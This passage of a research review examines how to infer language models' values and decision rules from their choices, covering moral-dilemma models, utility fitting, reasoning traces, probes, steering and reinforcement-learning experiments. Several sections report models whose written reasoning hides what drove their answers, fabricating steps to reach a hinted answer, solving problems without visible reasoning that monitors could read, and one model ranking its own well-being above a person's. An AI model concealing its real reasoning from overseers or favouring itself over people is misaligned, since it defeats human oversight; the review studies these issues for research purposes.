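The first chooser is almost indifferent between the two options and the third should find the gamble nearly worthless, yet they take the $40 equally often. This happens because the utility function flattens as *r* rises, so the difference in utility between the options shrinks until it is small compared with the noise. A researcher who saw only the 53% rate could not tell which of the two choosers produced it. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem with a utility function in which β multiplies the difference in risk, so raising β always makes the riskier option less attractive.

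In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008), Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved that quantal response equilibrium, which assumes that players make payoff-related mistakes, can fit any pattern of play in any game with a payoff table unless researchers restrict the mistakes further. For example, suppose a single chooser picks option B 70% of the time, even though option A is worth 10 and B is worth 0. We can still describe her as maximizing value with noise that averages zero, if the noise adds 15 to B's value 70% of the time and subtracts 35 the rest of the time.

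A stable preference plus unrestricted noise can fit any set of choices, so a researcher has to restrict the noise before she sees the choices. She can require, for instance, that it have the same distribution on every item. If larger stakes leave the noise unchanged, they should make choices steadily more decisive, which is hard to reconcile with how Grok's cooperation rose and fell as Han and colleagues scaled up the penalties. With a language model, she also knows the exact distribution of the noise from token sampling. But variation from wording and from different lines of reasoning has no known distribution, and giving each prompt its own noise would make the account unfalsifiable again.

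In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation asked them to diagnose the patient or defer. If the models base their decisions on the probabilities they state, then among patients given the same probability, the decisions should be unrelated to who is actually ill. This holds for any utility function and any noise that is independent of the patient.

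All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed the test, so the models' decisions used information missing from their stated probabilities. The size of the failure varied widely. Knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of the model's decision by less than 1% in four combinations, but by 23% for DeepSeek R1 on infants with fever. A researcher who relies on a model's stated beliefs to interpret its choices therefore needs to run this check for each model and task.

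## Identifying which values a model's choices express

Researchers often want to know what a model values, such as fairness, human life or its own survival. Consistency tests can't identify these values, because a model could satisfy GARP or fit a random utility model while holding any of them. Researchers need items on which the candidate values would lead to different choices.

### Dividing money

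A chooser dividing money with another person could follow at least four simple rules. She could maximize her own payoff, the total payoff or the payoff of whoever gets less, or she could minimize the gap between the two. Under all four rules, she would choose $7 each over $6 for herself and $2 for the other person. Three small items are enough to tell the rules apart. In each pair of amounts below, the chooser's comes first.

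| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $5, $5 | $5, $5 | $5, $5 |
| Option B | $6, $1 | $4, $12 | $6, $12 |
| Own payoff | B | A | B |
| Total payoff | A | B | B |
| Worst-off person | A | A | B |
| Least inequality | A | A | A |

The economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin used choices like these, between two fixed allocations. In another design, by James Andreoni and John Miller, people divide tokens that are worth different amounts to the two players. Suppose there are 60 tokens, each worth $1 if the chooser keeps it and $3 if she gives it away. A selfish chooser keeps all 60, and one who maximizes the total gives them all away. Someone who cares about the worst-off person and someone who dislikes inequality both keep 45, so that each player gets $45. These last two rules agree on every budget of this kind because the lower payoff is highest when the payoffs are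 equal. Item 3 separates them because option B makes both people better off but less equal.

A real chooser may fall between the rules. Charness and Rabin allow for this by giving the other person's payoff one weight, *r*, when the chooser is ahead and another, *s*, when she is behind, with the remaining weight on her own payoff. Option B is then worth 6 − 5*r* on item 1, 4 + 8*s* on item 2 and 6 + 6*s* on item 3, while option A is always worth 5. A chooser who answers A, A, B must have *r* above 0.2 and *s* between −1/6 and 1/8. Both the worst-off rule (*r* = 1, *s* = 0) and mild altruism (for example, *r* = 0.25, *s* = 0.05) fit these answers. Items with other payoffs would narrow the ranges.

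A model that always picks the first option would also match the least-inequality rule on all three items, so the researcher should ask each item in both orders.

### What standard moral dilemmas confound

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can prevent a great harm by causing a smaller one, for example by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. Psychologists call a choice to push *utilitarian*, because it leads to the best overall outcome, and a refusal *deontological*, because it respects a moral rule. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, explain that these labels don't distinguish between three influences on the choice. A person who pushes may care a lot about the five, care little about the rule against killing, or simply be inclined to act. For example, people with psychopathic traits push more often, but probably not because they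 care more about the five.

*Process dissociation* separates concern for outcomes from rejection of harm by adding a second version of each dilemma, in which causing harm does not lead to the best outcome. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* (Christov-Moore, Conway and Iacoboni, 2017) describes a dilemma in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers and a baby is about to cry. Smothering the baby saves the townspeople's lives in the standard version, but only saves them from forced labor in the added one.

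The method assumes that outcomes determine the answer with probability *U*. If they do not, a rule against harm determines it with probability *D*, and if neither does, the person accepts the harm. The probability of rejecting harm is therefore (1 − *U*)*D* in the standard version and *U* + (1 − *U*)*D* in the added one. Subtracting gives

*U* = P(reject, added version) − P(reject, standard version)

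*D* = P(reject, standard version) / (1 − *U*).

The added versions can distinguish two models that look identical on the standard dilemmas. Suppose both reject harm in 40% of the standard dilemmas. If one rejects harm in every added version, its *U* is 0.6 and its *D* is 1. If the other rejects harm in only half of them, its *U* is 0.1 and its *D* is 0.44.

But a model that never acts also gets a *D* of 1, because following the moral norm in these dilemmas always means not acting. The *CNI model* addresses this by including dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action. Its parameters are sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*).

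In an example from Gawronski and Ng, a hospital director is treating a student with a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can give her a drug that stops the virus from spreading but will kill her. In the other two, the director can save her life by sending her home, which risks spreading the virus. In one version of each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in the other it causes only stomach cramps.

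| Action | Virus | Norm | Consequences favor | Probability of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give drug | Deadly | Forbids it | Acting | *p₁* = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) |
| Give drug | Cramps | Forbids it | Not acting | *p₂* = (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) |
| Send home | Cramps | Requires it | Acting | *p₃* = *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) |
| Send home | Deadly | Requires it | Not acting | *p₄* = (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*) |

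Liu and Liao (2021) give these equations in *CAN Algorithm*. Consequences determine the answer with probability *C*. If they don't, the norm determines it with probability *N*, and if neither does, the person does nothing with probability *I*. With these equations, a model that never acts gets *N* = 0 and *I* = 1.

*More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared 89 people who scored high on a test of internet addiction with 38 who scored low. In the standard version, the high scorers accepted the harmful action 54% of the time and the low scorers 38%. The extra versions showed that the groups differed significantly only in their sensitivity to norms, which was 0.20 for the high scorers and 0.36 for the low scorers. From the standard version alone, this difference could be mistaken for greater concern for the common good among the high scorers.

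### The CNI model applied to language models

In *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, Wu and Deng (2025) gave three models all four versions of 12 stories, ten times each at temperature 0. The table shows how often each model accepted the action when told that nobody was observing its decision.

| Model | *p₁* | *p₂* | *p₃* | *p₄* | *C* | *N* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
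| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 9% | 8% | 75% | 58% | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 58% | 75% | 92% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

According to the estimates, DeepSeek-R1's answers reflect a readiness to act and a weak response to norms, with no sensitivity to consequences. It accepted 58% of the actions that were both forbidden and harmful overall. A researcher who used only standard dilemmas would have just the *p₁* column and would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek-R1 was far more utilitarian than the other models.

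Almost all the acceptance rates are multiples of one twelfth, as they would be if each model gave the same answer to a dilemma all ten times. If so, each cell has only 12 independent answers instead of 120, and the difference between DeepSeek's 67% and 58% comes from one story. The models' readiness to act may be unusual. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two other models were more likely than 285 people to endorse doing nothing in realistic moral dilemmas.

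The four versions can also test explanations for a change in a model's answers. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in groups of two or three. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 1.8. On the CNI stories, pooled over six models, ratings rose significantly only where the norm and the consequences both favored acting. The researchers interpret this as greater sensitivity to consequences. But *p₃* equals 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I*, so it also rises if *N* rises or *I* falls. A higher *C* should also have raised *p₁* and lowered *p₂* and *p₄*. The pooled result doesn't match a change in any one parameter.

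### Objections to the CNI model

Liu and Liao object that the CNI model assumes people consider consequences before norms. The assumed order affects the estimates, even though the choices may not reveal which order people follow. Suppose a chooser acts 60%, 10%, 90% and 40% of the time in the four versions. If consequences come first, *C* is 0.5 and *N* is 0.6, so norms seem to matter more. If norms come first, *C* is 0.71 and *N* is 0.3, so consequences seem to matter more. Both orders fit the choices perfectly, with *I* at 0.5.

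Liu and Liao instead recommend measuring how much each factor changes the rate of acting. Here, better consequences raise it by 50 percentage points and a norm in favor of acting raises it by 30, regardless of the order. For Wu and Deng's three models, the order hardly matters because *C* is close to zero.

Baron and Goodwin (2020) raise a more basic problem in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*. Someone who follows a deontological rule such as "First, do no harm" will often refuse to act, so counting that refusal as a separate preference for inaction removes part of what makes the person deontological. They also doubt that the norms are equally strong in both versions of a dilemma. In one story, a surgeon could kill a patient for his organs, and in the reversed version the surgeon could stop a colleague from doing so. The rule against killing is much stronger than any duty to stop a colleague,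 so a person who cares only about norms could look biased toward inaction.

Gawronski and Ng accept that norms may work differently when they forbid an action than when they require one, and that the order of the parameters is arbitrary. A researcher can partly check the equations, because they imply that *p₁* − *p₂* and *p₃* − *p₄* both equal *C*. She can also ask a model, in separate conversations, how strong the norm is in each version and which outcome is better. If the model disagrees with her about either, she can't interpret its choice the way the equations require.

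### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a model's whole ranking of outcomes instead of starting with a list of values. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

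They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and chose the values that best fitted the equation

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The equation fitted larger models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

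The most widely discussed results were *exchange rates*. The researchers fitted the utility of saving *n* lives in each country as *a* ln *n* + *b* and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

Such a rate can make a weak preference look extreme. If *a* is the same for both countries, the rate is exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*), which grows rapidly as *a* gets smaller. If *a* is 0.1, *b*₁ − *b*₂ is 0.23 and the square root in the equation is 1, the rate is ten to one. But the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time, and ten American lives over one American life equally often. The number of people saved therefore has little effect on its choices. To interpret an exchange rate, a reader also needs to know *a* and the choice probabilities.

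### Does forced choice create the preference?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed with the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, relabeled the options and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these changes, which is good evidence that the ranking as a whole doesn't depend on superficial wording. A high correlation over very different outcomes could still hide reversals between outcomes the model values similarly, as in comparisons between nationalities. All these prompts also required the model to choose.

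Requiring a model to favor one option makes a large difference to its answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and the model valued them equally. Without the midpoint, it favored some countries over others. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

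Forced choice may reveal a weak preference that a neutral answer would hide. A model with no preference should choose each country about half the time once the researcher averages over both orders, so a consistent departure from half needs an explanation. That explanation could be an association with a country's name that would never influence a decision when the model could stay neutral. Neutral answers are also hard to interpret, because developers may train models to give them to sensitive questions. It would help if researchers reported results from both formats and tested how much better one outcome must be before the model stops answering neutrally.

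### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model really wants an outcome, it might work harder to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this on the seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, whose fitted rankings had predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

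Three language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without access to the outcome each prompt had offered. The other rows in the table come from comparisons that show whether the quality of the work could change at all.

| Entry written with | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome | A dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| An instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% |
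| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row is 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect of preferred outcomes was small. The models could have done better work, since most of them did when told to try hard. The last row shows that outcomes in the prompt could affect quality, at least the kind that developers train models to avoid.

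The fitted utilities may still be meaningful. A professional translator may prefer one charity to another but translate equally well for both, and developers train models to do good work for whoever asks. The result rules out a strong link between preferences and effort in these tasks, but preferences might still affect other behavior. The paper cites a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice matched their preferences, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

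Models can also act against their own moral judgments. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examined cases in which an incentive moved a model's action away from what it had judged to be right. Asking the model to think about what was at stake before acting moved its action back toward its judgment, and had a larger effect than asking it to restate the situation at equal length. A researcher who measured only the model's judgments would therefore report different values from one who measured only the actions it took without reflection.

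### Prices that don't add up

A ranking shows which outcome a model prefers but not by how much, which also matters when a system makes purchases for someone. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels, then asked for dollar amounts in two ways. They asked for the most the user would pay for an item. They also gave the models two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

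If a single utility function in dollars produces all the answers, they must be consistent. Suppose a model's answers put the most the user would pay at $400 for flight X and $320 for flight Y. If both cost $250, its answer to how much cheaper Y must become to match X should be $80. If Z must be $20 cheaper than Y to match Y, a direct comparison of X and Z should give $100. The researchers averaged repeated answers to remove random variation, found the utility function that came closest to the averages, and measured what it left unexplained. Large inconsistencies remained after averaging, especially between the two kinds of question.

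The test assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the user. Someone with only $300 to spend would pay at most $300 for either flight, yet still want a discount to accept the worse one. Her answers would be reasonable but fail the test. Unless the description rules out such a limit, some of the disagreement between the two kinds of question could be legitimate. Either way, a utility function fitted to the answers to one kind of question may not predict the answers to the other. The test also concerns a model's estimate of what somebody else wants, so failing it is only weak evidence about whether the model has stable preferences of its own.

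### Litmus tests for trade-offs

Many decisions that people delegate to models involve a trade-off with no correct answer. For example, a model that assigns jobs to workers might raise output by giving the most jobs to the fastest workers, but this would make pay less equal. In a *litmus test*, the model does such a task many times and gets three scores. The litmus score measures where its choices fall between the two objectives, the reliability score measures how coherent those choices are, and the competency score measures how well it does the same task when given only one objective.

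The competency score helps distinguish a model's values from a lack of skill. If a model told only to maximize output gets 70% of what is possible, low output in the original task isn't evidence that it cares about equal pay. The reliability score helps show whether an average litmus score reflects a consistent preference, since a model that maximizes output half the time and equalizes pay the other half could have the same litmus score as one that always compromises.

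Robustness and generalization need separate tests. A researcher can test robustness by rewording the task to see whether the score stays the same, then test generalization by posing the same trade-off in another setting, such as dividing medical supplies between clinics. If the score changes in the new setting, the original score may describe how the model assigns jobs but not how much weight it gives equality.

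### Three readings of the same choice

Suppose a model consistently divides a budget equally between two clinics, although an unequal division would treat more patients. The model may prefer equality itself, it may have inferred that the user wants an equal division, or it may have learned a rule such as "split evenly when asked to divide something between two parties". All three explanations fit this choice, but they predict different choices when the question changes.

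| Change to the item | Own preference | Estimate of the user's wishes | Rule for the question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user mentions caring most about the number treated | Still equal | Unequal | Still equal |
| The same decision arises inside a scheduling task, with no request to divide anything | Still equal | Still equal | May change |
| An equal division would now leave almost everyone untreated | May change | May change | Still equal |

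This test should present the user's wishes as background information, because even a model that prefers equality may obey an instruction to maximize the number treated. A researcher can also ask the model the same question on behalf of two users described as having opposite values, then ask it in separate conversations what each user would want. If the model's choices match its predictions for both users, it is probably estimating their wishes.

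A question's wording can also hint at what the questioner wants. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave 12 models moral dilemmas with two extra options that offered a way out of the original conflict. The main prompt asked models to consider ethics, feasibility and how well each option resolved the conflict. When the researchers removed these criteria, all 12 models chose the extra options less often. When the prompt asked only about resolving the conflict, 11 of the 12 chose the extra options more often than under the main prompt. The models may have treated the criteria as the questioner's wishes, or the criteria may have triggered a learned way of answering. Either way, the main prompt's wording influenced the models' choices.

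Changing the audience is another way to look for deference, but the results can be hard to interpret. When Wu and Deng told models that others would observe their decisions, Qwen accepted about 8 of the 24 actions that a norm required, instead of 12. An attempt to please observers would more naturally have raised that number. Llama's answers changed by only about one story, and DeepSeek's by about four.

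Some combinations can't be separated by any change to the item. A model that has its own preference for giving users what they want would make the same choices as one that merely estimates and follows their wishes. The choices don't show how to divide the explanation between the two, just as they don't for an agent's planner and reward. Both models will follow a wish the user has expressed, so the distinction matters more when nobody has expressed one, as when a model divides a budget overnight under a one-line instruction. To learn what the model will do in that case, the researcher has to include items that give no clue to anyone's wishes.

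## What reasoning traces, internals and training experiments add

Two rules can recommend the same choice but need different information to reach it. Researchers can therefore sometimes tell the rules apart by studying how a chooser reaches its answer, even when its choices fit both. Economists have done this by recording what people look at before they choose. Researchers can read a language model's written reasoning, measure and alter its internal activity, or train it in one setting and see what changes in others.

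### What people look up

Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, had 45 students play 18 games on a computer that hid each payoff in a box and recorded every click. Students could open any box as often as they liked, but only one at a time, and they could not take notes.

Here is one of the games, with the payoff of the player who chooses a row listed first.

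| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 53, 86 | 24, 19 |
| Middle | 79, 57 | 42, 73 |
| Bottom | 28, 23 | 71, 50 |

A level-1 player treats Left and Right as equally likely. Her three rows then average 38.5, 60.5 and 49.5, so she picks Middle. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent. That opponent's columns average 55.3 and 47.3, so he picks Left. The level-2 player's best response to Left is also Middle.

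The level-1 player needs all six of her own payoffs and none of her opponent's. The level-2 player needs all six of her opponent's, but only the three of her own that go with Left. A student who picks Middle without opening any of her opponent's boxes can't have worked out the level-2 answer.

The order of the clicks also matters, because someone comparing two payoffs will tend to open them one after the other. To check this, the researchers taught a separate group of students to find equilibria and paid them to do it. These students opened every payoff they needed in 98% of cases, and in 89% they consecutively opened the ones they had to compare.

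The candidate set had nine rules: level-1, level-2, equilibrium, the best-case and worst-case rules, maximizing the total payoff, best-responding to how the students actually played, and two rules that eliminate dominated options before treating the rest as equally likely. For each rule *k*, the researchers sorted every search into levels *j*, according to how much of what the rule needs it included. Let ζₖⱼ be the probability that a follower of rule *k* searches at level *j*, and let εₖⱼ be the probability that she then picks at random from the *c* options. In a single game, the joint probability of her search level and her choice is

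ζₖⱼ × [1 − (*c* − 1)εₖⱼ/*c*] if she makes the rule's choice, and

ζₖⱼ × εₖⱼ/*c* for each other choice.

Multiplying these probabilities over the 18 games gives a likelihood for each rule, which goes into a mixture model. Suppose a student opens her own six payoffs in the expected order, opens none of her opponent's and picks Middle, which fits both the level-1 and level-2 rules. By the paper's estimates, a level-1 player has a 95% chance of searching that thoroughly and then a 67% chance of making the level-1 choice. A level-2 player has only a 6% chance of missing something she needs, and then an 85% chance of making the level-2 choice. The evidence therefore favors level-1 by about 12 to 1.

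| Rule | Share from choices alone | Share from choices and look-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 24%* | 45% |
| Best-case | * | 2% |
| Level-2 | 50% | 44% |
| One round of elimination | 18% | 0% |
| All others | 9% | 9% |

*Level-1 and best-case players make the same choice in all 18 games, so choices give only their combined share.

With look-ups, the researchers could assign 43 of the 45 students to one rule with at least 90% probability, compared with 38 before. They could also separate two rules that lead to the same choices. A best-case player only has to find her largest payoff and can search in any order, while a level-1 player has to compare averages. Of the 11 students whose choices had fitted both rules, ten now looked like level-1 players and one like a best-case player.

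The larger shifts in the table are less secure. When a more cautious model let look-ups affect only a student's error rate, the shares hardly moved from those based on choices alone. In the full model, level-1 players picked at random about 50% of the time, up from 29%, so the group gained students whose searches fitted the rule better than their choices did. The model also does not account for some rules' search requirements being harder to meet than others. The researchers put the share for one round of elimination at 0% to 20%, depending on how far one trusts their assumptions about search.

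A researcher could run the same experiment on a language model by giving it a tool that reveals one payoff at a time. If the model never requested a payoff, the researcher could rule out decision rules that need it. The order of requests would be less informative than it was for the students, who reopened boxes to refresh their memories. A model wouldn't need to do this, because everything it has seen stays in its context.

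### Written reasoning

Written reasoning shows which considerations a model mentions. In a game against a copy of itself, a model might write that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does, or that the copy will reach the same answer. A researcher can also check whether the model's choice follows from its stated belief, as Zhang and Sarkar did for depth of reasoning. If a model writes that its opponent will go Left in the game above and then picks Bottom, it isn't best-responding to that belief.

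A reasoning trace often contains more than one reason that could by itself explain the choice. In one price-setting game, Kimi K2.6 cooperated after arguing that an identical model would match its choice and remarking that puzzles like this are often "designed to elicit this cooperation". An evidential reasoner would have cooperated, but so would a model giving the answer it thought the questioner wanted.

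A trace may also omit the reason that determined the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a trace as faithful when information passes from the prompt to the reasoning and then to the answer. In an unfaithful trace, the prompt affects the answer directly, even if the reasoning sounds plausible. One test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. For example, a researcher could replace "my copy will choose as I do" with "my copy chooses independently" and let the model continue. If the model still cooperates, its choice probably didn't depend on the original sentence.

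Experiments with hints show that reasoning traces often omit what influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt suggested an answer. Models usually adopted it and wrote a justification, but almost never mentioned the hint's influence. In one case, a model that had been told the answer was 4 worked backward and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mention their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. In a decision-theory test, the name "Newcomb" or a remark about what philosophers think could act as a hint.

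*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning traces tend to be faithful when the model can't do the task without them, but also that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. The trace of a long calculation with unfamiliar payoffs should therefore reveal more than an explanation of a famous problem. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings, the hardest mathematics problems they solve this way would now take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from six. Calculating the expected payoffs in Newcomb's problem takes far less work, so the calculation's absence from a trace is no evidence that the model didn't do it.

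A stated reason is still useful as a hypothesis. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models self-consistent, describes a method of building new prompts from the factors cited as decisive in a trace and checking whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. If the stated reason for cooperating is that the other player is a copy of the model, the researcher can substitute an unrelated player. If the stated reason is to get the highest total payoff, she can change the payoffs so that defecting achieves that.

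### Beliefs inside the model

A model computes lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes a prompt. A *probe* is a simple statistical model that researchers train to predict some fact from those numbers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B to predict things the models had to infer during games, such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card. They also asked the models to state the same information. The probes were more accurate than the models' statements in four out of five comparisons.

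The difference matters for identifying a rule, because whether a choice fits the rule depends on which belief is used. Suppose option A is best only if the opponent plays A more than 60% of the time. A model states a probability of 50%, a probe decodes 70%, and the model picks A. That choice maximizes expected payoff under the decoded belief but not under the stated one.

In 1,000 repeated games with two options, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best response to each decoded belief. That response earned more than the model's own play about 95% of the time. They conclude that models hold useful beliefs but act on them poorly.

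That conclusion assumes both that the probe found a belief and that the model was trying to maximize its payoff. A similar predictor that used only the history in the prompt did nearly as well on the opponent's strategy, so the decoded belief may be little more than a tally of past moves. The same predictor was close to chance on the equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the model's activations did contain something it had worked out about those. A model with a goal other than maximizing its payoff would also depart from the best response, but the prompt told models to maximize their points, and some departures were plainly errors. For example, models often gave the best option a probability above 90% when its label was "A", but much less when it was "B".

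A probe that finds the probability used by EDT or CDT would also not show that this probability determines the model's choice. EDT uses the probability that the copy cooperates *given* that the model cooperates, while CDT uses the probability that the copy cooperates whatever the model does. A model that can explain both theories may well represent both probabilities whenever it reads the problem.

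### What steering can establish

Researchers can test whether a representation affects choices by changing it. *Steering* means adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to a model's activations while it writes. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B by subtracting its average activations during selfish responses from those during altruistic ones. In the dictator game, the model gave away $15 out of $100 on average without steering and up to $55 with it.

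The experiment shows that this change in activations can make the model more generous. It doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to decide how much to give, or that "altruism" is the right name for it. Steering strongly away from altruism also increased the model's offers, which is odd if the direction simply sets how much weight the model gives to the other player's payoff.

In a trust game, applying a forgiveness vector made the model's responses sound more forgiving, but the model sent less money to a partner who had betrayed it. It explained that a small transfer was a careful way to rebuild confidence. A researcher who read only the explanations would have misjudged its strategy.

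Sun and Zhang made separate vectors for how altruistic the model was and how altruistic it expected others to be. The expectation vectors changed its predictions about other players more than the altruism vectors did, so the model's altruism and its expectations of others are at least partly distinct internally. If researchers could adjust expectations without affecting values, they could check whether a proposer's offers fall when it expects responders to accept less, which would help tell whether a fair offer came from a selfish proposer.

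However, more than one steering vector can produce the same behavior. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared vectors made from seven kinds of training prompt across 36 sets of questions. Vectors for the same behavior pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Two researchers could therefore find different "altruism" vectors that both increase giving, much as two rules can predict the same choices. Braun also found that the vectors' effects varied from one question to the next and were unreliable for many behaviors.

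A failure to steer can also have more than one explanation. When Sobotka and colleagues used steering vectors to push models toward a different belief about their opponent's strategy, play moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models may make little use of that belief, or they may store it in a more complicated form that the vector only partly captures.

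Steering would be more informative if combined with discriminating items. If a steering vector raises the weight a model gives to a copy's points from 0 to 0.6, a model following CDT should start giving up 1 point so that the copy gets 2, but should still refuse to give up 4 so that the copy gets 5. If the vector only makes the model say yes to generous-sounding options, the model should accept both trades.

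### Training a model against its copies

In August 2026, researchers reported a more direct intervention on decision theory, in which they trained Kimi K2.6 with reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to produce answers that score well. The model trained on 32 one-round games, each against another instance of itself with the same prompt. Some were stories about rival shops or climbers. In others the model wrote a haiku, and mentioning a river counted as cooperating. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognized the structure of the games.

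Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. A lone cooperator lost 1 point, and a lone defector got 2 points in some games and 10 in others. Kimi gave 16 answers to each prompt. Each answer's score was the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then made answers that scored above the average for that prompt more likely and the others less likely.

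| Cooperators among the 16 | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The table uses the games in which a lone defector gets 2 points. A defector always scores 1.13 more than a cooperator, because the other answers in the group are the same whether a given answer cooperates or defects. CDT makes the same comparison. Training therefore favors defection at every step until all 16 answers defect and score 0, although each would have scored 1 if all had cooperated.

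After 70 training steps, the researchers asked Kimi which decision theory is correct. In 1,000 answers, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this favorable to CDT would occur about once in 190,000 times. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, so widespread confusion about the theories probably doesn't explain the shift.

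### One disposition or a learned association?

The training might have given Kimi a general disposition to judge acts by their causal effects. A simpler explanation is that Kimi had learned from texts to associate defecting in a prisoner's dilemma with CDT, so training it to defect might have led it to favor CDT and give the answers it knows CDT recommends. A third possibility is that it only learned to defect.

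| Test after training | Judges acts by their effects | Favors the theory called CDT | Has a habit of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked which theory is correct | May name CDT more | Names CDT more | No change |
| Predictor problem with no second player | Follows CDT | Follows CDT if it recognizes the problem | No change |
| Game in which cooperating pays more whatever the copy does | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

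The results count against a mere habit, because only three of the 24 changed answers concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Eight involved several parties, seven involved a predictor, three involved a cooperation game called a stag hunt, and three were abstract. But this spread doesn't help decide between the first two explanations, since a model that has learned what CDT recommends can apply it to all these questions.

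As described earlier, the trained model changed its answer when asked about LessWrong, which makes it less likely that the model has a single, stable disposition. When another question mentioned that LessWrong users favor one-boxing by nine to one, the share of answers preferring CDT rose from 12% before training to only 25% after.

Defecting in the training games isn't clear evidence of causal reasoning. Suppose Kimi follows EDT and thinks its own rate of cooperation is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If it cooperates, the probability that its copy does too is 2/3, and if it defects, 1/3. Cooperating is then worth an expected 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of a point and defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so EDT also recommends defecting. Under EDT, Kimi would cooperate only if it considered its choice stronger evidence of its copy's choice than this. Training could therefore have changed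 how closely Kimi expects its copy's choice to match its own, rather than its decision theory, though that alone wouldn't explain why it endorsed CDT more often.

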